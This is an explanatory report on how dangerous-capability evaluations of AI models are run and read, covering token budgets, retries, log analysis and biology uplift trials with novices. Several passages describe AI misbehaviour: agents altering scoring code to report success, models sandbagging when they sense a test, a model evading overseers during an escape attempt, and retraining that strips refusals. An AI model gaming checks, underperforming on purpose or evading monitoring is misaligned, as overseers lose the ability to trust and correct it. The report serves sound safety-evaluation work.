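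Small differences between high scores could matter in an attack with many steps. If a novice follows a model's advice through 20 steps and any mistake ruins the project, a model that is right 97% of the time at each step will get the novice through all 20 about 54% of the time. At 99%, the figure is about 82%. A novice who can notice mistakes and ask again will do better, so reliability matters less than these figures suggest. But an evaluator who sees scores of 97% and 99% on a 100-question test could easily dismiss the difference as chance and wrongly treat the models as equally useful.

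A capability index can link old tests to new ones, so that progress remains visible after any one test is saturated, but only while the index includes tests that are still difficult for the best models. On a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI in Epoch AI's index, a gain of five points in ability can raise the expected score from 50% to 74%. Near the top, the same gain raises it only from 98% to 99.3%, which is too little to measure reliably. If an index shows that a new model is well above one that already needed strong safeguards, that is a good reason to keep the safeguards. But an index can't show that a model is safe, because its scores don't correspond to known levels of danger.

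### Building harder tests

The simplest way to make a test harder is to remove the easy questions. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt, a physics benchmark, by dropping the 30 of its 70 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining 40 separate the best models more clearly. But with so few questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if the questions are treated as a random sample.

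Writing new questions is expensive, and harder questions are more difficult to check. Zhai and colleagues had two independent teams of experts propose repairs to Humanity's Last Exam and another group choose between them, but more than a quarter of the exam remained uncertain. Cai says that tests beyond the level of human experts will require new tools. If no expert can reliably answer a question, evaluators may need to run an experiment to check the model's answer.

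Hard questions about weapons also have to be secret, partly because they could help an attacker. Artificial Analysis has moved towards private test sets to stop developers from gaming the tests. But secrecy means that outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test. Epoch AI points out that companies have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions, and suggests giving more weight to tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio. That seems the best compromise, because an outside body could use the same secret questions on every company's models. However, Epoch AI notes that outside testers may not get access to the newest models before release.

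A harder test may also miss the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. Every model could score 100% and still be harmless if that level lies above the hardest question, and even a model that scores zero could be dangerous if it lies below the easiest one. Evaluators therefore need questions above and below that level, which a test designed to separate the best models may not have.

Questions that most virologists get wrong are much more relevant to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which is about replacing top specialists, than to CB-1, which is about helping beginners. Leading models already beat most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, so harder questions would provide little evidence about whether a beginner could use the models' advice.

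## How much a score depends on the way the model is tested

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a model can use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A model that failed at 10 million tokens might have lacked the skill or might only have run out of tokens, and its score would be the same either way.

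Evaluators also choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and whether to train the model further. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to the configuration tested unless it includes how the testers elicited those capabilities.

### Larger token budgets

For its July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability*, AISI ran frontier models on tasks in hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare, and recorded how success rates changed as the token budget grew. Most of the hacking tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system and find hidden text. The models solved about 8% of these only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

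AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in token budget raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

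The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs to do it, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found this on its own hacking tasks and on software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. AISI roughly estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. A serious attack on a real organisation is likely to be a long task, so tests with a small budget miss the kind of ability that matters most for safety.

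Newer models gain more from a large token budget. Many older ones lost track of long tasks or could not recover from an early mistake, so extra tokens helped them little. AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the improvement task by task. Newer models solved harder tasks, and on most benchmarks they also solved them more consistently over five runs. They needed fewer tokens per solution on only four of six benchmarks, so more efficient token use explains less of the gain.

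The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A company that compares its new model with an older, safer one on a small budget could find them similar, even though the new one would perform much better with more tokens.

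Larger budgets do not always raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues averaged scores over six models and compared the averages at the budgets evaluators typically use with those at larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
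| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for these tests can already be large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model reached its limit even with a small budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a medical conversation offers little chance to do that. None of the study's seven benchmarks covers weapons-related biology, so we can't tell from it how much a small budget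 understates a model's ability there.

### A budget that changes the verdict

AISI had already warned about small token budgets in March 2026, after running hacking tests alongside the security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. In AISI's tests, each doubling added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points in this example.

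Suppose a company treats a success rate below 10% as ruling out a dangerous hacking capability. It tests the model with 2 million tokens, gets 5% and releases it without extra safeguards. With 4 million tokens the rate would have been just over 10%, and with 50 million it would have been 30%, so in either case the company would have reached the opposite conclusion.

The larger token budget is also cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At a 30% success rate, $10 a run is about $33 per success, which almost any criminal could afford. Irregular suggests using cost per success to choose the budget, because it falls as the budget grows and then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. That seems right for judging what a criminal with little money could do. A state could afford to spend well beyond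 the cheapest point, so a tester worried about states has to raise the budget until the scores level off.

A limit in minutes also puts slower models at a disadvantage. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit-design benchmark, the same time limit cut off GLM-5.3 Flash in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also slow the model down. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that most of the difference between two harnesses disappeared when the agents had more time.

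Even token limits are hard to compare, because testers count tokens differently. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and the provider stores, or caches, that text so that rereading it takes less computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached tokens in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts each cached token as a tenth of a new input token and each output token as two new input tokens. A run with 1 million output tokens, 4 million new input tokens and 45 million cached tokens uses 50 million tokens by the first method and 2 + 4 + 4.5 = 10.5 million by the second.

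### Prompts, tools and further training

A model's score can depend heavily on the prompt. *Augur* (2026) describes a model trained to recommend one of five actions in decisions about products and policies. It got none of 11 cases right with a generic prompt and 73% right with the prompt it had trained on. With the generic prompt, it recommended actions that were not among the five, which the scoring program marked wrong. The zero was mostly a failure to use the expected format, so it showed very little about the model's judgement.

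Most effects are smaller. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), adding 12 graded examples to the prompt raised a single model's accuracy at marking essays by about 5 percentage points and a team of models' accuracy by almost 10. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared three ways of prompting GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to solve detective cases and found no clear difference. A tester can't know beforehand how much the prompt will affect the score, so trying several is an easy precaution.

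Missing tools also lower scores. The research group Transluce improved an agent's performance on a hacking test by 10% by installing software packages that the test's standard set-up lacked, and Epoch AI found that a better harness could add up to 20% on a programming test. An attacker who saw that a package was missing would install it. *Frontier Lag* cites earlier work by METR in which better elicitation changed the results on certain agent tasks much more than switching to another version of the model did.

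Further training can have the largest effect on a score, especially when the original model refuses to answer. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. The zero measured the model's safeguards, which anyone who downloaded it could remove.

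The model remained well below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained model was still below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking. That is much better evidence than a low score from the released version, because OpenAI had tried to do what a skilled and well-funded attacker would do. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models it used for comparison, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them.

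### Repeated attempts

Many tests give a model one attempt at a task that an attacker could try all day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge lacks it every time. If a model has an independent 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, 20 attempts per task will raise its score to about 64%. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, its score will stay at 5% however often it tries.

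Real models fall somewhere in between. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed token budget into ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score from 42% to 61%. If each attempt had even a 20% chance of solving every question, ten attempts would have solved 89% of the questions. The score on TerminalBench rose only from 66% to 72%, partly because each attempt at a long task needs a large token budget to make progress.

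Models also repeat themselves within a run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers to the same problem without telling them which were right. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

An attacker also has to recognise the attempt that worked. This is often easy in hacking, because a successful attack gives the attacker access to the system. It is seldom easy in biology, where somebody would have to try each version of a protocol in a laboratory to find out which one was sound. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because the evaluators gave credit if any of the answers was correct, and a user without the answer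 key would not know which one to believe.

Without an answer key, a tester can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss on two biology tests and found no improvement. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger reason to distrust a low score in hacking than in biology.

### Best performance and reliability

An attacker who can retry freely depends on the model's best performance, but someone who must avoid any mistake depends on its reliability. Kelly and colleagues measured both on questions that people find easy. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations. The best five models were able to answer the questions, but not consistently. They lost more than ten points on average when they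 had to be right every time, yet scored 100% when one success in four was enough.

The gap is probably wider on this test than on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Images also caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may exaggerate how unreliable models are on text-only tasks.

Scores from a single try can hide large differences in reliability. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) tested two OpenAI models three times on the same 25 engineering problems. The difference between their first-run scores was small enough that it could be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems all three times, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them all three times.

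For misuse, the right measure depends mainly on how much a failed attempt sets back the person misusing the model. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can work on a private copy, where a failed attempt costs a few dollars and nobody notices. One success may then work against every computer that runs the program, so a test of this threat should allow many attempts and count the best. Someone trying to grow a virus could lose weeks of work and scarce materials by following one wrong instruction, and a novice often can't spot the error. A test of that threat should therefore measure how often the model is right.

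A model that tries to escape human control usually needs to be reliable, because one mistake could alert its overseers. If it had a 99% chance of avoiding notice at each step, it would get through 100 independent steps unnoticed only 37% of the time. But if nobody is watching, or if failed attempts look like ordinary errors, the model can keep trying, and its best performance matters more. An evaluator therefore has to know how good the monitoring is before deciding whether to measure reliability or best performance.

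### Reading the logs

A pass or a fail doesn't show how the model reached the result. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of logs, which record an agent's actions step by step, and combined their findings with reports from other evaluators. Some scores were too high because agents had taken shortcuts, such as finding the solutions to hacking challenges on blogs, copying a bug's fix from a later version of the same program, and altering the evaluation code so that it reported success.

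Other scores were too low. Faulty use of tools accounted for more than half of the failures in some evaluations. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. On a hacking test, AISI found that models sometimes refused and sometimes stopped working without explanation, and the test counted both as failures.

Kirgis and colleagues also checked all 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Half the tasks had errors or ambiguities, such as an answer marked correct that broke the airline's written policy. On average, 13 models solved 20.8% of the 50 tasks in all five attempts. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 40.0%. These averages imply that the models solved only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks in all five attempts.

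Reading logs also involves judgement. A team at Amazon separately reviewed the same 50 tasks as Kirgis and colleagues, and the two teams disagreed about nine. Language models can read logs much faster than people, but GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as flawed while Kirgis and colleagues found 25, so people still need to check a sample. Reading logs is worth the effort for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a tester who finds that a model failed because a tool was missing can install the tool and run the test again.

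An agent that takes a shortcut by altering its own scoring program shows some skill at getting around controls and a willingness to use it, though it has not shown that it can do the task. An evaluator who deleted the run would lose evidence about a danger other than the one being tested.

### Leaked answers

A model can also get a question right because the answer was in its training data. Developers sometimes include test questions on purpose. OpenAI used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the extra training for gpt-oss, so a high WMDP score from that version would be weak evidence of how well it handles new questions. OpenAI used other tests to measure that version's progress. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them, which should slow their leakage into training data. An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test, so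 *Agent in a Bottle* blocks certain websites and has another model check every run for leaks.

Leaked test questions raise scores, so a model that does badly despite them probably lacks the ability. Leakage is a bigger problem when the score is high, because a company can dismiss a real danger as memorisation. New questions can show whether a model only memorised the answers, as they did when OpenAI checked Astra's hacking score against recently discovered flaws. On a test of hazardous facts, memorisation is a weaker reason to dismiss a high score, since a model can still pass on memorised facts to a user.

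Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform. A bigger budget or better tools would not correct for that.

### What a tester should report with a low score

McFadyen and colleagues checked how 61 sources, including benchmark papers, system cards and leaderboards, described their tests. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not say how many times the model had tried each task. A low score from such a source can't reassure anyone, because readers have no way of knowing how hard the testers tried. Before it can, the tester needs to report:

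- the limits on tokens, time, steps and money, and the method of counting tokens
- scores at several budgets, and whether they were still rising at the largest
- the prompts, tools and harness, and whether a likely attacker could get better ones
- the number of attempts, any feedback the model received and how the testers chose which answer counted
- how they dealt with refusals and, if users can retrain the model, what further training achieved
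- how many failures the logs traced to broken tools, faulty tasks or grading errors
- what they did to detect leaked answers and deliberate underperformance

Scores at several token budgets are probably the most expensive item to supply. McFadyen and colleagues consider a model to have levelled off if, at its current rate of improvement, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point to its score. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds. AISI is trying to find the smallest informative budget for a given test and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

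A low score goes out of date even if the model stays the same. In 2024 AISI listed developments that should prompt new tests, including web search or other new tools, a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, and better agent software from other companies. Falling prices also make a score outdated, because an attacker can buy more tokens with the same money. A tester who set a token budget to match what an attacker could afford would have to raise it and retest the model as tokens became cheaper.

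## Trials of novices solving biology problems on a computer

By the middle of 2026, at least nine studies in biology had compared people who could use a language model with people who could not. Two of the studies tested people at two levels of experience, so there were 11 comparisons in total. In only two of these did people work in a laboratory, and both involved novices. In the other nine, people worked on a computer: three comparisons involved novices, three involved people with some training and three involved experts. Most of the evidence about uplift in biology therefore comes from people writing answers or plans.

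### From the model's score to the user's

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions, but METR (2026) points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use that ability. On a benchmark, the model receives a complete question and its answer is graded directly, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the reply. A novice can therefore do worse than the model alone, but could also do better by consulting several models, looking things up and challenging doubtful answers.

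An uplift trial measures what the model adds to what people can do with the internet alone. Researchers can assign each person to one group, ideally at random, so that the groups are similar. Or they can have each person alternate between working with and without the model, which cancels out differences in ability. But people who alternate may learn something from the model that helps them later without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

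### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used both designs. Ten of their 57 participants came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, these ten answered questions from six task sets, alternately with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the longer exercises in the remaining two sets, and each person stayed in one group, with or without models.

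| Task set | Subject | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | routine laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | general biology research | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | advanced research problems | 20 | 6 hours |
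| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | programming for biological tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | one design exercise in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants working with models could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, as well as a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports. They could also use Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the study. Participants working without models could search the web but had to avoid the AI summaries in the search results. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes.

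After adjusting for variability, Zhang and colleagues found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Assisted novices did better on seven of the eight task sets. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for novices without models, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 10.4%. The widest gap was on one ABC-Bench exercise, where assisted novices scored 77.8% and unassisted novices scored 16.7%. On another ABC-Bench exercise, both groups scored zero.

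An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results for six of the task sets depend on the same ten people. The participants also knew whether they had access to a model, and most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Someone stuck on a virology question with only a search engine might have given up sooner than a determined attacker would, which would exaggerate the uplift.

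Strict marking also makes the gap look larger. The Virology Capabilities Test gives no partial credit, so with five independently judged statements per question, a score of 5.1% would mean getting 55% of the statements right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 27.7% would mean getting 77% right. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the fivefold rise in the score.

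### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They describe this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the description. But odds are not the same as accuracy. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

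odds = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219. Accuracy equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it rises to 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%. This is an increase by a factor of about 3.6. A factor of 4.16 would have raised accuracy to 21%.

The difference is small here because both accuracies are low, but it grows quickly as the starting accuracy rises.

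| Accuracy without models | Accuracy with an odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

The figure "4.16 times more accurate" can't be applied to people who already got half the questions right, because it would predict an accuracy of 208%. The two accuracies are more useful than either ratio for judging danger. A novice who improves from 5% to 18% is still wrong more than four times out of five. If the starting accuracy is fixed at 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an assisted accuracy of about 12% to 27%.

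### Novices, experts and models working alone

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and assisted novices beat the experts on three. These included the Virology Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

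The comparison favored the novices, who could use models and had up to 90 minutes for each question. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use the internet but not models. The results show that a novice with a model and plenty of time can answer some specialist questions better than a specialist with less time and no model, but not that the novice has become as capable as the specialist. The specialist would also have been better prepared for a problem outside the test.

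On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored novices who could use several models. Models alone scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices using models scored 25.3% and 42.2%. Many novices could have raised their scores by pasting the question into a model and copying its answer.

In a study that Scale Labs ran with SecureBio and two universities, 83% of assisted participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. For example, suppose a model is right 49% of the time, and a novice accepts its answer half the time and otherwise relies on personal judgement that is right 5% of the time. The novice will score 27%, compared with 49% for always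 accepting the model's answer. Scale Labs concludes that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on its capability.

The safety margin this gap provides could shrink as users learn to trust models more and as agents that do the whole task leave users fewer opportunities to introduce errors. But deferring to a model is a good strategy only when the model is usually right. Assisted participants who said they were 100% confident were correct only about 45% of the time.

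Assisted novices most clearly outperformed models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended problems. That may be right, but there were only 18 questions, and five correct answers would give a score of 27.8%. The novices could also search the web, and a few found questions from the exam posted there in full, so the researchers ended that part of the study early.

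Few participants seem to have struggled with the models' safeguards. In their written comments, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty, which is widely misquoted as 89.6% reporting little difficulty. A language model sorted the comments, and its labels are evidently rough, since it also recorded refusals by a model for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model. The result is still a warning that safeguards did little to stop people getting help with these questions, though they might have blocked more requests for explicit help with a weapon.

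### The exercise on which models did not help

In Long-Form Virology, the exception among the eight task sets, people without models scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 15 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers gave everyone a published paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues think this turned the exercise from a literature search into a test of reading comprehension. If so, much of the help models give novices on this kind of task may be in finding the right source, and someone who already has the source gains little.

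The scores of models working alone are harder to compare with these. The models did not receive the paper, although they had web access and consistently found suitable literature. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero on those. The researchers accidentally omitted one required part from the instructions for people, so they marked one section on seven criteria for people and ten for models. The last two problems do not affect the comparison between the two groups of novices, who had the same instructions and marking.

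This exercise resembled a real project more than any of the short questions did, so the lack of uplift deserves attention. But one exercise can't show that uplift disappears on long tasks. Assisted novices did much better on two of the three exercises in ABC-Bench, the other set of long exercises.

### Trials of planning

In earlier trials, people wrote plans for an attack. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, report on 15 small teams that played malicious groups. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a language model. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours. Experts then rated how viable the plans were.

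The ratings of the two kinds of team did not differ significantly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

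A study that divides 15 teams roughly in half has a good chance of detecting a benefit only if the typical assisted team does better than about 93% of the unassisted ones. RAND's result is therefore evidence against a very large effect from the models of summer 2023, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. OpenAI ran a larger trial in 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

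Anthropic reported stronger results in May 2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average. People using Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, and those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant made at least one critical error.

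Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Its upper threshold was the fivefold uplift that seems impossible with a control score of 25%. Anthropic also stated this threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, and Epoch AI suggests a formula that would make the two versions agree:

raw uplift = (assisted score − control score) / assisted score

When the assisted score is five times the control score, this formula gives (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. That may be where 0.8 comes from, but it is equivalent to the fivefold threshold, which the assisted group cannot reach if the control group scores 25%. If raw uplift is the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would need 25% + 80% = 105%. Anthropic may have expected the control group to score below 20%, but this remains unresolved.

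The lower threshold mattered more in practice. Opus 4's uplift was below that threshold of 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out serious help for novices. This was a sensible judgement because the groups were so small. Anthropic gave margins of 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. Within those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times.

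Such trials were rare at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, later ran a much larger trial, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with a pre-release model and another without it. A third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second. The experts who graded the plans did not know which participants had used the model.

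The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. They found no material uplift in biology, but the rule was demanding, and a model that helped people write plans but not revise them would have failed it. The model's instruction was rated expert-level or better for 19% of the assisted biology plans, but such instruction evidently did not give people a large enough advantage over those who had only the internet.

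### An answer on a page

The main advantage of these trials over benchmarks is the control group. On Long-Form Virology, novices with a model scored 53.4%, and novices without one did just as well. Without that comparison, the score might have looked like proof that a model could guide a novice through an advanced project. The trials also expose problems that arise only when a person is involved, such as misplaced confidence and reluctance to accept a correct answer.

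The outcome is still a graded answer. Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from existing benchmarks, so any answer-key errors or unrealistic questions in those benchmarks also affect the trial. The participants received a well-described problem and never had to notice that an experiment was going wrong. They also got no feedback from the physical world. Such feedback could have hurt them by exposing bad advice or helped them by showing what to fix.

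In a planning trial, experts judge plans that nobody will carry out, and their judgments can differ widely. In Amazon's trial, scientific experts gave the assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, while experts on terrorism and security gave the same plans 25%. Anthropic regards text-based trials as much weaker evidence than performance under real conditions, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

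*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) summarises the evidence as a large uplift in information and a low, uncertain uplift over the whole pathway to a weapon. This fits the contrast between Zhang's result and Amazon's, but the two trials also used different models, participants and scoring, so the contrast can't show how much of the difference comes from planning being harder than answering questions. Neither trial can show whether a novice could carry out the advice, which is why *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) ran its trial in a laboratory.

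Zhang's participants used models from 2025, and newer models score higher on their own. In November 2026 Reflection AI reported that its open model Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The models in Zhang's trial averaged 41%, though on a different selection of questions. A novice using Beam would probably do better than Zhang's novices did, but nobody can calculate by how much, because the relation between a model's score and its user's score varies by test. Assisted novices matched the average model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but scored only about half as much as a model alone on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test.

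## Trials of novices working in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) finished the three most important tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The result surprised many experts because models from the same period had more than tripled novices' accuracy on written biology questions.

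### Five tasks and no instructions

The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports in full. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from the biological sciences. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

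The laboratory had all the necessary equipment, but participants received goals instead of instructions. They had to choose a method, work out how to use the machines and pick their supplies from a list that included items they did not need. They could repeat a task as often as time allowed. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The warm-up task was to measure small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three tasks are a proxy for making a virus from its genetic code. The fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

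| Task | With models | Without models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of people with models succeeding against 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). That comparison is a little less trustworthy because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and having a model may have affected who stayed.

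The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the final step of cloning. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead at 16.) These leads are not independent, because anyone who finishes a task has passed every earlier step in it, so a lead at the first step tends to carry through to the later ones. In an analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached, the probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The results also depend on which steps are counted. At a separate halfway mark for virus production, which the researchers had set in advance, the two groups were level at 13%.

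### What nine completions can rule out

The gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). There were only nine completions, and two more in the model group would have put that group ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

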